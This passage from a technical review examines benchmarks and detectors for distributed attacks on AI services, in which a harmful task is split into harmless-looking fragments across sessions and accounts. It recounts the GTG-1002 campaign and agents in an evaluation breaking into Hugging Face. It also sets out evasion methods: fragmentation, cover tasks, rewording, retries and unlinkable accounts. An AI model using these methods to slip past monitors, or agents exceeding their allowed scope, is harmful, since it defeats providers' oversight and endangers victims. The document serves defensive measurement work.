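# How benchmarks of distributed attacks on AI services are made harder: number of fragments, time gaps, cover tasks and rewording

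## What is a distributed attack benchmark, and which settings make it harder?

In a distributed attack on an AI service, an attacker splits a harmful task into small requests that each look harmless and sends them through separate conversations, agent runs or accounts. The attacker then combines the answers elsewhere. A benchmark for such attacks is a test set that researchers use to measure how often a detector catches them and how many ordinary users it wrongly flags.

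The best-known real distributed attack is an espionage campaign labelled GTG-1002. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and made the case public on 13 November, according to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) report in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that the attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against thirty victims. An orchestrator, a program that plans and assigns work, split the operation into "small, seemingly innocent" jobs that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic recognised the misuse later, by combining evidence from separate sessions. Azarafrooz (2026) adds in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* that the agent carried out roughly 80–90% of the intrusion itself, after the attackers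 had presented the work as authorised security testing.

The attack involved many pieces, many sessions, a respectable cover story and a large service's ordinary traffic, so we can't tell from this case which of these features hid it. Benchmarks are meant to test these features separately. Here, a fragment is one piece of the split task, a session is one conversation or agent run that starts without memory of the others, and a campaign is all the fragments that serve one harmful goal, whatever accounts they come from.

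Benchmark campaigns are far smaller than real ones. *FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds 24 campaigns from incident reports, including GTG-1002, and splits each into 4 to 16 fragments. It keeps only the parts of an attack that are easy to describe to a single agent, so its version of GTG-1002 is much smaller than the real operation, which targeted about thirty organisations. Azarafrooz's CSTM-Bench has 109 attack fragments for 26 types of attack, an average of 4.2 per type. By comparison, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates frontier models, counted about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which took part in the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). Because those agents were running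 in a test and not for an outside attacker, the incident is evidence of how large a campaign can get, but much weaker evidence of how well innocent wording hides one.

### The parts of a benchmark

Every benchmark here starts from a list of harmful goals. FragBench takes its goals from incident reports, so they are realistic, but the evidence that attackers used a language model varies. Somebody directly observed this in 13 of the 24 campaigns, and nobody has confirmed it in 6. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) instead had a model write 4,800 candidate questions for their Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD). They kept the questions that weak models get wrong, safety-trained models refuse, and strong models without safety training agree on. Fifty biology questions remained, along with some on cybersecurity. The filter matters because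 an attacker whose own unguarded model can do the whole task has no reason to send fragments to a guarded service.

Someone then has to split the goals into fragments. In FragBench, a language model did this once, in advance, and a second author checked the result. Its makers concede that a real attacker would probably split goals on the fly. Brown and colleagues (2026) came closer to that by giving the whole task to a weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, which hands narrow jobs to gpt-5.2 agents with fresh contexts and combines what they return. The weaker model solved none of the selected tasks alone but 36.7–40.0% as a supervisor, so the stream contains attacks that work. Without a check of this kind, a detector can get credit for stopping attacks that would have failed anyway. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also included a check, applied to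 491 synthetic programming tasks. Every returned piece had to pass its own tests, and the assembled whole had to pass another. Of the 491 tasks, 262 qualified, and 91 of those had enough harmless counterparts for the main experiments.

Harmless traffic needs to be designed at least as carefully as the attacks. Mehta and colleagues first generated standalone harmless sessions, which were almost trivial to separate from attacks, because attacks come in chains. They then wrote harmless chains of similar length, with the same tools and similar amounts of text, but warn that unmeasured differences may remain. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three language models to split both harmful and harmless goals, so that a detector cannot succeed just by recognising the splitter's style. CSTM-Bench includes 14 scenarios of ordinary work and another 14 that resemble attacks but stay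 within the rules, such as a long series of routine approvals followed by one more request.

The benchmark then puts all of this in order. In a causal test, the detector judges each request without seeing later ones, as in a live service. Labels record which requests belong to a campaign. The label usually follows from how the request was produced, but in the 91-task benchmark the text can be entirely neutral. An attacker and an ordinary programmer ask for the same function, and only the destination of the answer makes one request harmful. Sun and colleagues therefore rotate the attacker's role among equivalent requests while keeping the text, order and accounts the same, so that a detector gains nothing from learning the quirks of the dataset. The benchmark also needs a detector to test and a scoring rule, which may count single fragments or whole campaigns.

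### The settings, on one example

Suppose a bakery runs an assistant for its customers. The assistant may answer any single question about baking, but it must not give out the complete recipe for the house honey cake. A rival who wants the recipe asks about the flour, the honey, the oven and the resting time, and writes the four answers on one sheet of paper.

The attacker could also ask twelve narrow questions. Each would look less suspicious than the four broad ones, but there would be more of them to notice, and he would depend on more answers. Using more fragments can therefore make the attack harder or easier to detect, and one has to measure which effect is stronger.

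The attacker can send all four questions from one account or spread them over four. The number of linkable groups matters more than the number of accounts. A linkable group is a set of requests that the service can tell belong together, for example by a shared login or payment card. Four accounts on one card form a single group. If each account has its own card and the accounts share nothing else, there are four groups, and a detector that keeps one file per customer has four files with one question in each.

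The gap between the rival's questions can be measured in time or by the number of other requests that arrive in between. He can ask them all within ten minutes or ask one a week. A detector that deletes its records after a day loses the earlier questions if he waits longer than that, while one that keeps only the last thousand requests loses them once enough other traffic arrives. The pattern of the gaps can also vary. CSTM-Bench arranges its sessions in five ways, including a slow escalation, bursts separated by long quiet periods, and a flood of harmless sessions before the attack.

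The rival can ask about icing and order candles between his real questions. These are cover tasks, harmless tasks that the attacker's own accounts perform between or around fragments. If he mixes 36 of them at random with his 4 real questions, the last ten requests on his account contain, on average, one question about the recipe. He can also put a question inside a long message about his kitchen. CSTM-Bench pads its messages in this way, and the attack typically makes up 2–20% of the text. It also pads the harmless messages so that attack messages can't be identified by their length.

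Everybody else's requests are background traffic. Here two settings get tangled. If $n$ fragments fall at random among $m$ other requests, the average number of other requests between neighbouring fragments is

$$\frac{m}{n+1}.$$

The average gap between the rival's four questions is 8 requests when the bakery receives 40 other requests, and 80 when it receives 400. Adding background traffic to a benchmark therefore also lengthens the gaps, counted in requests, even if the clock time stays the same. Brown and colleagues (2026) compare streams with ten times and a hundred times as much harmless as harmful traffic, so their comparison includes the effects of both the added traffic and the longer gaps. Dilution is the drop in detection caused by harmless material around the fragments when the detector can read all of it.

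Some background requests are harder to tell apart from the attack than others. A customer whose own honey cake has collapsed may also ask for the oven temperature. Her request is a matched control, meaning a harmless request for the same capability as one of the attack's fragments. The question alone gives the bakery no reason to refuse the rival and serve her. The 91-task benchmark varies the number of matched controls, from 1 to 26.75 per initial attack request in the main test. It also varies whether these customers return under recognisable accounts or appear to be new each time.

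Another setting is the wording of each fragment. The rival can ask for the temperature outright or claim to be testing a thermometer. FragBench applies six styles to each fragment, such as a helpdesk ticket or a compliance audit, and then has a model rewrite whatever a judge still refuses. Rewording has a limit, because a request can be disguised so much that it no longer reads as a request. The failures that Mehta and colleagues had to repair by hand included fragments on which the agent took no action.

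If the assistant refuses a request, the attacker can reword it or try again from a new account. Sun and colleagues allow one, two or five attempts per piece in the 91-task benchmark. A test that ends a campaign at the first refusal favors the defender because it leaves out these retries.

### The kinds of detector

A single-session judge, the standard safeguard and the usual baseline, is a classifier or language model that reads one request or conversation and returns a verdict or a score between 0 and 1. It is a stateless monitor because it uses nothing from earlier sessions. In the bakery example, it receives a question about an oven. The other detectors are stateful monitors, which keep evidence from earlier requests and judge it together.

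The most direct way to add memory is to put all incoming messages, from all sessions, into one long prompt in order of time and have a language model decide whether they contain an attack. No message is left out as long as the full log fits in the prompt. It does in CSTM-Bench, where the largest scenario has about 133,000 tokens (word pieces) and there is room for a million. However, the model gives its verdict only once per batch, and the agent may have answered long before then. Azarafrooz also describes a weakness specific to this design. Lines that look innocent in their own sessions can combine in the log to form an instruction to the model reading it.

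A bounded-buffer reader passes only a selection of entries to the language model, so its design depends mainly on how it selects them. BSD's simple version keeps a rolling window of one user's most recent queries, fewer than a hundred, and an attacker can push earlier queries out by asking harmless questions. Its better version uses a classifier to score queries one at a time and keeps the 30 most suspicious from the user's whole sampled history. CSTM-Bench uses a buffer of 50 entries and leaves the ranking rule open. Ranking queries by individual suspicion can miss a fragment that looks too harmless to enter the buffer. BSD's version also assumes that the provider can trace all queries to one user.

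Online clustering across accounts drops that condition. In the monitor of Brown and colleagues (2026), a judge of one session first scores the new request. An embedding model turns the request and its context into a vector $e_t$, and the monitor finds the cluster whose centre $c_j$ is most similar:

$$j^\star = \arg\max_j \langle e_t, c_j \rangle.$$

If even this similarity is below a threshold, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins the existing cluster and shifts its centre. A second language model checks the request if it is suspicious on its own, or if the sum of the highest scores in the cluster is large enough. This model reads the request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones, from any account, and allows or refuses it. The comparison is fast enough for live traffic because it uses cluster centres instead of all past transcripts.

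This works to the extent that fragments of one campaign resemble each other, and Sun and colleagues think they often do not. For example, a question about wiring and one about fertiliser have little in common as text. They therefore train TwinGate's encoder on known attacks, so that fragments of one harmful goal land close together whatever their topics. TwinGate blocks a request that lands too close to an earlier one. To limit false alarms, it first uses a second encoder, without this training, to look for a nearly identical earlier request. If there is one, TwinGate reuses the earlier verdict.

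A ledger of released capabilities records what the service has handed out. Let $I_h$ be the set of pieces that task $h$ requires, and $\mathrm{Cap}(B)$ the pieces that an ideal answer to request $B$ supplies. Each answer adds $\mathrm{Cap}(B)$ to the attacker's collection, and the attacker succeeds once it contains all of $I_h$. The detector is meant to keep a copy of that collection and withhold the answer that would complete it, but this requires knowing whose answers to record together. A single ledger for the whole bakery fills up on the first busy morning with answers to four honest customers, while a separate ledger for each linkable group of accounts never fills if the rival's four accounts have no visible connection. The 91-task benchmark tests both arrangements with an exact map from requests to pieces, an advantage no real service would have.

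In FragBench, a graph model over users and sessions represents each event in an agent's use of tools as a node with 121 features. Edges join events that follow one another, share a session, mention the same file or network address, or have similar arguments. Widely used file paths get little weight because they would otherwise connect every user to every other. Connected events form a chain, which takes the highest suspicion score of any event in it. Two features of this set-up probably make the graph model look more effective than it is. FragBench's fragments usually pass intermediate results to each other through named files, a trail that an attacker who copies results by hand would not leave. The model also works from traces of completed runs, so its scores measure how well it recognizes attacks afterwards, not whether it could interrupt them.

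### What each benchmark varies and what it holds fixed

The table counts a setting as varied only where the researchers changed it and kept the goals the same. A wide range of values in a dataset is not enough, because other things may change along with the setting. FragBench's campaigns run from 4 to 16 fragments, but each campaign has a fixed number, so a longer campaign also has a different goal and different tools. CSTM-Bench likewise ties each of its five orderings to particular types of attack. Its catalogue allows for up to 500 sessions for one type, but the release has about 1,100 sessions for 54 scenarios, or about 20 per scenario.

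Unlike the other benchmarks, DecomposedHarm, by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2025), keeps all fragments of a goal in one conversation. Its figures here come from the TwinGate paper, where Sun and colleagues compare its 4,641 intents (goals) with 250,625 of their own. However, the second figure is their count of harmless intents, and they have 8,681 harmful ones.

| Benchmark | Material | Varied, with the same goals | Fixed |
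| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BSD, Brown and colleagues (2025) | 50 biology questions, plus some on cybersecurity | Number of fragments (for attack success); share of harmful queries; length of a user's history, 10 to 400 queries | One known account per user; no time gaps |
| DecomposedHarm, Yueh-Han and colleagues | 4,641 intents | No setting in the TwinGate comparison | One conversation; one split per intent; no unrelated requests |
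| CSTM-Bench, Azarafrooz | 26 attack and 28 harmless scenarios | Wording: original and rewritten | Ordering for each attack type; rate of harmless filler; detector has access to all sessions of a scenario |
| TwinGate's corpus, Sun and colleagues | 3.62 million requests, with 8,681 harmful intents | Splitting model (three) | No account data; one interleaved stream |
| FragBench, Mehta and colleagues | 24 campaigns in 100 variations each; 25,400 fragments | Wording: six styles, then rewriting against a judge; names and addresses | One split per campaign; user and session on record |
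| Stream of Brown and colleagues (2026) | 50 distributed attacks among coding-agent and web-chat traffic | Background traffic, 10 or 100 times the harmful traffic | Splitting program; a fresh context for each fragment |
| 91 tasks of Sun and colleagues | 365 pieces; 11,393 matched controls | Grouping and number of matched controls; attempts per piece; the attacker's wording, padding and accounts | One split per task; caps on false blocks |

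## What is the difference between catching a fragment and catching a campaign?

Fragment recall, written $q$ below, is the share of attack fragments that the detector flags, and campaign recall is the share of campaigns that it flags. Researchers usually count a campaign as flagged when the detector flags at least one of its fragments. This is called the OR rule because the campaign's verdict is the logical OR of its fragments' verdicts. Under this rule, if the bakery's detector flags only one of the rival's four questions, it has caught a quarter of his fragments and his whole campaign.

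Campaign recall in this sense can count a campaign as caught even if nobody noticed it. A stateless monitor may refuse the question about the oven and keep no record of the other three. The evaluator knows that the four questions belong together and credits the monitor with catching the whole campaign, even though the bakery has seen only one odd question.

### Independent flags

Suppose the detector flags each fragment with the same probability $q$, and a flag on one fragment makes a flag on another neither more nor less likely. It misses a given fragment with probability $1-q$ and all $n$ fragments with probability $(1-q)^n$. Campaign recall is therefore

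$$C = 1-(1-q)^n.$$

By the same reasoning, if the detector wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless sessions, an innocent user with $n$ sessions receives at least one flag with probability $1-(1-f)^n$.

| Fragments or sessions | Campaigns caught at $q$ = 5% | Innocent users flagged at $f$ = 2% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 22.6% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 33.2% |
| 50 | 92.3% | 63.6% |

A detector that misses 19 fragments out of 20 still catches almost two thirds of 20-fragment campaigns by flagging at least one fragment. It also flags a third of ordinary customers who use the service 20 times. A customer with 50 harmless sessions is about as likely to be flagged as an attacker with 20 fragments, so a service that suspended accounts after one flag would suspend both at about the same rate.

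Campaign recall can rise even while each fragment gets harder to see. Say an attacker splits a task into 5 fragments and the detector flags 10% of them, which gives a campaign recall of 41.0%. He then splits the same task into 20 blander fragments, of which the detector flags only 5%. He has halved fragment recall, but campaign recall has gone up to 64.2%. To break even when going from $n$ to $n'$ fragments, he has to push fragment recall down to

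$$q' = 1-(1-q)^{n/n'},$$

which is 2.6% in this example. For small $q$ the rule of thumb is that four times as many fragments must each be about a quarter as visible. Whether real fragments fade that fast is something one has to measure.

The defender faces a similar trade-off. If the bakery wants to flag at most 1% of innocent customers with 20 sessions each, the detector can wrongly flag only about 0.05% of their sessions, one fortieth of the rate in the table. If a threshold that strict also cuts $q$ from 5% to 0.5%, campaign recall at 20 fragments drops from 64.2% to 9.5%.

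A service can reduce false alarms by waiting for two flags instead of one. With 20 fragments or sessions and the rates in the table, this rule catches 26.4% of campaigns and flags 6.0% of innocent users. An attacker is more than four times as likely as an innocent user to trigger it, compared with about twice as likely under the OR rule. But the service must know that both flags concern the same person, and it gives out more answers before it acts. Sun and colleagues measured a related drawback for TwinGate. When they required three similar earlier requests for a block instead of one, still with false positives below 0.2% of harmless requests, campaign recall fell from 0.77 to 0.51, and the first block came at fragment 4.11 on average instead of 2.65.

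### Flags that come in clusters

The formula for $C$ doesn't hold when flags are correlated, and flags within a campaign probably are. The same program splits the task and often gives all the fragments the same kind of cover story, so a cover story that hides one fragment is likely to hide the next.

Take a detector with a fragment recall of 5% and campaigns of 20 fragments. If it flags every fragment of one campaign in twenty and nothing in the others, campaign recall is 5%, and it stays at 5% however many fragments there are. If instead every campaign contains exactly one fragment that gives it away, campaign recall is 100%. Independent flags give 64.2%. In general, fragment recall only fixes a range,

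$$q \le C \le \min(1,\,nq),$$

when all campaigns have the same number of fragments.

A milder and more plausible case is a detector that flags 10% of fragments in half of the campaigns and none in the other half. Average fragment recall is again 5%. Campaign recall is 43.9% at 20 fragments and 49.7% at 50, and it can never exceed 50% because the detector flags nothing in half of the campaigns. The independence formula gives 92.3% at 50 fragments. Applying the formula to the average $q$ overestimates campaign recall whenever fragment recall differs between campaigns and flags within each campaign are independent.

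Correlation also changes the burden on innocent users. A locksmith who asks about locks all day may be flagged week after week, while a florist is never flagged. Fewer users are then flagged than the formula predicts, but the same people are flagged repeatedly. In both cases, researchers can't reliably convert a paper's rate per fragment or session into a rate per campaign or user, so they have to measure the latter directly.

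### What each benchmark counts

The published scores use different units, often within the same paper.

| Benchmark | Counted on the attack side | Counted on the harmless side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brown and colleagues | Campaigns with at least one refused request | Conversations with a refusal |
| TwinGate, Sun and colleagues | Harmful goals with at least one blocked fragment | Blocked requests |
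| CSTM-Bench, Azarafrooz | Flagged attack scenarios | Flagged scenarios, plain and hard ones separately |
| FragBench, Mehta and colleagues | Flagged attack events | Flagged harmless events |
| 91 tasks, Sun and colleagues | Tasks for which the attacker obtains every piece | Blocked matched controls; blocked background requests |

In its headline result, TwinGate reports recall per harmful goal (about 0.77) but false positives per request (below 0.2%). If flags on harmless requests were independent, a rate of 0.2% would give a user who sends 20 harmless requests a 3.9% chance of at least one wrongful block. That is still modest, but it is about twenty times the per-request rate.

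Brown and colleagues treat a campaign as recalled when the monitor denies any harmful request in it. All requests from the attacker's agents count as harmful for this purpose, even routine ones such as listing the files in a folder, so refusing that request counts as much as refusing the decisive step. They measure timing separately as time to detection, the number of attacker turns before the first flagged one. It is zero if the monitor denies the first harmful turn and equals the campaign's full length if the monitor misses the campaign.

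This convention keeps missed campaigns in the average, but it can give a miss a better score than a catch. Lower scores are supposed to be better, yet a 6-turn campaign that the monitor misses scores 6, while a 30-turn campaign that it stops at turn 11 scores 10. High percentiles are also hard to interpret. With a hundred times as much harmless as harmful traffic, Brown and colleagues report a TTD99, presumably the 99th percentile of time to detection, of 25.4 turns for their stateful monitor and 37.2 for a standard one. At that operating point, the stateful monitor still misses 15% of campaigns. The slowest 1% are therefore probably long campaigns that it never caught, which makes TTD99 a poor measure of how quickly it stops the rest.

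TwinGate measures timing by the average position of the first blocked fragment. This average can only include campaigns that the detector caught, because the others have no blocked fragment. An average of 2.65 means that the attacker has received about 1.65 answers before the first block. Position 2 is close to the best TwinGate can do, because it normally needs an earlier fragment for comparison.

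CSTM-Bench has the largest set of timing scores. Azarafrooz records whether a detector flags an attack before 25% of its fragments have arrived, before 50%, or at any point (the 100% score, which is the same as plain detection). Attacks average 4.2 fragments, so the 25% mark falls at about the first fragment and these steps are coarse. Detection depth gives the position of the first detection on a scale from 0 (immediate) to 1 (never). The headline recall score counts attacks detected before the fragment that carries out the harmful objective. Some attackers in this benchmark add a last session claiming that everything before it was an authorised drill, and a detector that withdraws its alarm in response loses credit for the detection.

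FragBench scores single events in an agent's use of tools. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ (the share of flagged events that really belong to attacks) and recall $R$ (the share of attack events that the detector flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Mehta and colleagues report scores of 0.88 to 0.96 for seven detectors that use information from across sessions. An agent can work on one fragment for up to 16 rounds, so a fragment that triggers many tool calls can count many times as much in the score as one that needs a single call. The score also doesn't determine campaign recall. With precision and recall both at 0.9, a detector may have flagged 90% of the events in every campaign, or all the events in 90% of the campaigns and none in the others.

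The single-prompt judge in FragBench scores near chance, but this is not independent evidence about such judges. FragBench rewrote any prompt the judge refused, which pushed both the judge's fragment recall and its campaign recall towards zero before testing began.

CSTM-Bench also reports an F1 score, but uses one minus the false positive rate in place of precision. The two F1 scores therefore measure different quantities, in addition to counting different units.

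### Blocking without recognising

Attack success rate is the share of campaigns in which the attacker obtains every fragment he needs. If each flag blocks an answer, he needs all the fragments, and he never retries, attack success is $1-C$. Retries raise it. Suppose again that there are 20 fragments, each with a 5% chance of refusal, and that the attacker retries each refused fragment once with the same chance of refusal. He loses a fragment only if both attempts fail, so he obtains all 20 with probability $(1-0.05^2)^{20}$, or 95.1%. Campaign recall is still 64.2%, but the detector stops only 4.9% of campaigns.

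Retries can also help the defender if the detector remembers them. Based on TwinGate's recall, roughly 23% of attacks should get through, but an automated attacker succeeded in only about 9% of cases, compared with 99% without a defence. Sun and colleagues explain that the attacker's failed attempts also entered TwinGate's memory and made later fragments easier to match.

In the 91-task benchmark, Sun and colleagues average attack success within each family of related tasks and then across families, so that a family with many similar tasks does not dominate. They count a piece as obtained when the service releases the answer, and separately report whether the returned code works. An attacker who gets three pieces out of four has failed under this score. This may be generous to the defender, because the benchmark only ensures that the attacker's own model can't do the whole task, and that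 model might still be able to write the missing piece.

Attack success has a more serious weakness, which is that a service can lower it without recognising anybody. Suppose the service refuses every request with probability $p$, whoever sends it. An attacker who needs $n$ pieces and has up to $R$ attempts at each then succeeds with probability

$$(1-p^R)^n.$$

The tasks in this benchmark need about four pieces each. With a single attempt per piece, refusing 10% of requests at random cuts attack success from 100% to 65.6%, and refusing 25% cuts it to 31.6%. Every request is equally likely to be refused, but an attacker needs all four to get through and an honest customer needs only one, so random blocking hurts the attacker more per task. The defender loses this advantage once the attacker retries. At 25% refusal, attack success rises to 77.2% with two attempts per piece and 99.6% with five.

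Sun and colleagues therefore also compute a ratio,

$$\rho = \frac{\text{share of attack requests blocked}}{\text{share of matched controls blocked}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that the detector blocks attackers and honest users with the same need equally often, as random refusal would. If the denominator were instead the block rate for people asking for cake recipes, any detector that recognised the topic would look good.

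One tested detector is a language model that judges each new request together with a running summary of earlier ones. In the main test, it blocked 0.64% of matched controls and reduced attack success to 97.64%. Refusing 0.64% of requests at random would reduce attack success to about 97.5% for four-piece tasks. The measured ratio was 1.015, with an uncertainty range that includes 1, so the detector reduced attack success by about as much as random refusal would have.

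On task families that the defences had not seen before, the same detector reduced attack success to 2.54%, but it also blocked 64.73% of matched controls, and the ratio was only 1.23. The detector probably does block attackers more often than controls, since the ratio's range of 1.10 to 1.35 excludes 1, but the protection came mainly from refusing most people who asked for these functions.

An overall false positive rate can hide that cost. If a share $\pi$ of harmless requests asks for one of the protected capabilities, the service wrongly blocks

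$$\pi \times \text{(matched controls blocked)} + (1-\pi) \times \text{}.$$

The detector blocked 0.075% of ordinary background requests on these families. If one harmless request in a hundred were a matched control, its overall false positive rate would be about 0.72%, even though two thirds of the people sending matched controls would get no answer. To keep a low overall rate from hiding such failures, Sun and colleagues set separate limits of 1% for matched controls and 0.5% for background requests.

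### False alarms under the OR rule

CSTM-Bench gives an example of how the OR rule affects harmless users. Azarafrooz applies the rule to a per-session judge, so a scenario counts as flagged if the judge flags any session in it. On the dilution split, the part of the dataset with the original wording, this judge catches all 26 attacks. A language model that reads the full log of each scenario catches 23.

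However, the judge also flags 3 of the 14 plain harmless scenarios (21%) and 9 of the 14 hard ones (64%), while the full-log reader flags none of the plain ones and 7 of the hard ones. The harmless scenarios have about 17 sessions each, so if false positives are independent across sessions, a rate of about 1.4% per session is enough to produce the 21%.

Some of the 26 catches may also be luck, because the OR rule counts an attack as caught even if the only flagged session in its scenario is harmless. The judge flagged 113 sessions in the attack scenarios, but those scenarios contain only 109 fragments, so at least four flagged sessions held no labelled fragment. Each attack scenario also has about 20 harmless filler sessions. If the judge wrongly flags 1.4% of these too, it would flag at least one filler session in about a quarter of the attack scenarios.

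Scenario length matters for the same reason. Attack scenarios average 24 sessions and harmless ones about 17. A detector that flagged 10% of sessions at random would catch roughly 92% of the attacks and flag 83% of the harmless scenarios, so it would seem slightly able to tell them apart only because the attack scenarios are longer.

The 64% is also odd because Azarafrooz designed the hard scenarios to look suspicious through their pattern across sessions, which the per-session judge has no access to. The judge's flags must come from the wording of single sessions, which suggests that some of these scenarios are hard for a reason Azarafrooz did not intend.

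### An early-detection score that does not measure earliness

CSTM-Bench's headline recall score equals its plain detection score to three decimal places in all six rows of results, which cover three detectors, each tested on the original and the reworded attacks. The recall score should be lower whenever a detector notices an attack too late. Two of the scoring rules explain why the two scores match.

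When no fragment of an attack carries the label for the final harmful step, the paper counts the attack as "detected before the final step" if it is detected at all. The paper gives three different counts of the attack types that do have such a label: 6, 16 and 19 out of 26. If 6 is right, the two scores are identical by definition for the other 20 types.

The other rule removes the difference for the rest. The full-log reader returns one verdict per scenario, after the last message. To turn this verdict into a detection time, the scoring program marks every fragment of the attack as detected, including the first. The recorded detection therefore comes before the final step whenever there is an earlier fragment, even though the model had already read the final step when it answered. The OR rule likewise reduces the per-session judge's verdicts to one per scenario.

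The third detector, the bounded-buffer reader, gives the same language model its entries sorted by suspicion rather than by time. Azarafrooz concedes that this makes the score harder to interpret as a measure of timing, but only for this detector. The same concession should apply to the full-log reader, because a verdict given after the whole log can't have stopped anything in it.

Detection depth has a similar problem. The mean depth on the original attacks improves from 0.35 for the full-log reader to 0.30 for the buffer, but this could reflect fewer misses rather than earlier detection. A miss scores 1, and the buffer misses one attack while the full-log reader misses three. If a detected attack scores about 0.25, the position of the first of four fragments, two extra catches lower the mean over 26 attacks by about 0.06, which is enough to account for the entire improvement. Measuring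 earliness would require running the detector again after each new session and recording when its verdict first changes.

### One campaign under several scores

Suppose the rival asks the bakery about the flour, the honey and the oven, each from a new account. The detector lets the first two questions through and refuses the third. He opens another account, says he is testing a thermometer, and gets the oven temperature. Then he asks about the resting time and gets that too. He has sent five requests and received one refusal.

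On the same day, 40 honest customers ask for one of these four facts, and the bakery refuses 8 of them. Another 4,000 customers ask about other things and all get answers.

| Score | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Campaign recall | 1 of 1 |
| Detected before the final question | Yes |
| Time to detection | 2 turns |
| False positive rate per harmless request | 8 of 4,040, or 0.2% |
| Fragment recall | 1 of 5, or 20% |
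| Matched controls blocked | 8 of 40, or 20% |
| Ratio of blocks, attacker to matched controls | 1 |
| Attack success | 1 of 1 |

The rival has the complete recipe, and the detector was no more likely to refuse him than an honest customer who asked for the same thing. A paper that reported only the first four rows would leave this out and describe a detector that caught the campaign early and bothered almost nobody.

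## What happens when a task is split into more fragments?

As the bakery example suggested, splitting a task into more fragments makes each one less suspicious, but it also gives the detector more fragments to compare and the attacker more answers to combine. The benchmarks have measured parts of each effect, mostly on different tasks and with different detectors.

### Fragments, sessions and requests

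An attacker who uses more fragments usually opens more sessions and sends more requests too, and many benchmarks let all three numbers grow together. The bakery's rival could vary them separately:

| What the rival does | Fragments | Sessions | Requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asks his four questions in one chat | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Asks each question in its own chat | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Asks twelve narrower questions, three per chat | 12 | 4 | 12 |
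| Asks each of the four in its own chat and adds six questions about icing | 4 | 4 | 10 |

The rival sends the same four questions in both rows, but a judge that reviews one session at a time sees the whole campaign in the first row and a quarter of it in the second.

The order of the requests also matters. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack program with separate settings for the number of rounds, the questions per round and the total number of queries. Twelve questions can be sent in one round of twelve or four rounds of three. With four rounds, the program reads the earlier answers before it writes the next questions.

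The counts in a paper often mix these quantities. In one attack transcript from Brown and colleagues (2026), three subagents (agents that work for the orchestrator) examine the same file with different tools and return the same answer, so ten subagents may cover fewer than ten pieces of the task. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) built DecompBench from 253 harmful tasks on databases, code repositories and similar workplace systems. A language model splits each task into 3 to 9 subtasks, 6 on average, and the agent starts each one with an empty conversation. The splitting instructions also call for at least one harmless filler step, so some subtasks add nothing the goal requires.

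### One context against many

A language model's context is the text it can read when it answers, and each session has its own. Brown and colleagues (2026) compared attacks that stay in one context with attacks spread over many. They used difficult exercises from Cybench, a set of security puzzles in which the solver has to find a hidden string. The monitor, always gpt-4.1-mini with the same prompt, had to decide whether an agent was working on a security task or on ordinary software.

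They tested four attackers. The first gave the whole task to gpt-5.2 directly, and the second used an existing multi-agent program without the new disguise. The third split the task but sent all the pieces through one conversation (a sequential attack). The fourth spread the pieces over subagents with separate contexts (a distributed attack). At modest false positive rates, the monitor caught essentially all sequential attacks and about 20% of distributed ones. On average, it detected a sequential attack while the attacker was still gaining access, whereas a distributed attack could get through almost the entire exploit before detection.

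This is good evidence that a stateless monitor can lose most of its recall when an attacker moves to separate contexts. It doesn't isolate the effect of the contexts, because the distributed attack also runs on a different program, divides the work differently and presents every job as ordinary engineering. A cleaner test would show the monitor the same fragments twice, once as a single conversation and once as separate ones.

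The 20% figure is also hard to reconcile with a later result in the same paper. When Brown and colleagues mixed distributed attacks into ordinary traffic, the stateless monitor caught 75% of campaigns while refusing something in 2.7% of harmless conversations. They do not explain the gap between 20% and 75%, but the first figure may count conversations and the second campaigns. An example stream in the paper has 272 harmful conversations. If these belong to the 50 attacks in the experiment, each attack has about 5.4 conversations on average. A monitor that independently flagged 20% of them would flag at least one conversation in about 70% of campaigns, which is close to 75%. This explanation is a guess, and the two experiments may differ in other ways.

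### What a single fragment gives away

BSD tests the simplest kind of splitting, in which a small model turns one hard question into several questions that each make sense alone. Brown and colleagues (2025) measured how well Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier, can distinguish the pieces of harmful questions from the pieces of acceptable ones. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier gives a random harmful item a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing would get 0.5. Llama Guard scored 0.60 on split questions and 0.71 on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to stop a model from refusing.

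Training the classifier on a fifth of the prompts then raised the scores to 0.76 and 0.89. This test favours the defender, since the training examples came from the same attack program. Split questions were still harder to recognise. Adding BSD's buffer of a user's most suspicious queries raised the AUC of a larger model, Llama 3 70B, from 0.71 to 0.86.

BSD's only evidence on the number of fragments is a plot of a small Llama model's internal activations. Brown and colleagues found that questions from finer splits lay closer to harmless ones. This supports the expectation that finer splits are harder to detect. But the plot reduces thousands of dimensions to two and comes with no detection rate, so it doesn't show how quickly the evidence of an attack weakens as the number of fragments grows.

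The fragments in DecompBench look about as harmless as its builders could make them. Kothamasu and colleagues showed all 1,522 fragments, one at a time, to three safety classifiers, which labelled about 97% of them harmless. If each fragment had an independent 3% chance of being flagged, a classifier would still flag at least one in about 17% of six-fragment campaigns.

The agents are another stateless check, because they can refuse a subtask. Six of the seven agents refused 88.3–96.4% of the tasks when they received them whole. After splitting, they refused at least one subtask in only 5.5–16.6% of tasks, with GPT-5.6 Sol refusing most often. The seventh, the small open model Qwen3-Coder-30B, went from 23.8% to 1.8%. These figures compare whole tasks with split ones, so they do not establish whether splitting a task into twelve pieces would lead to fewer refusals than splitting it into six.

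### How the clustering monitor adds up weak evidence

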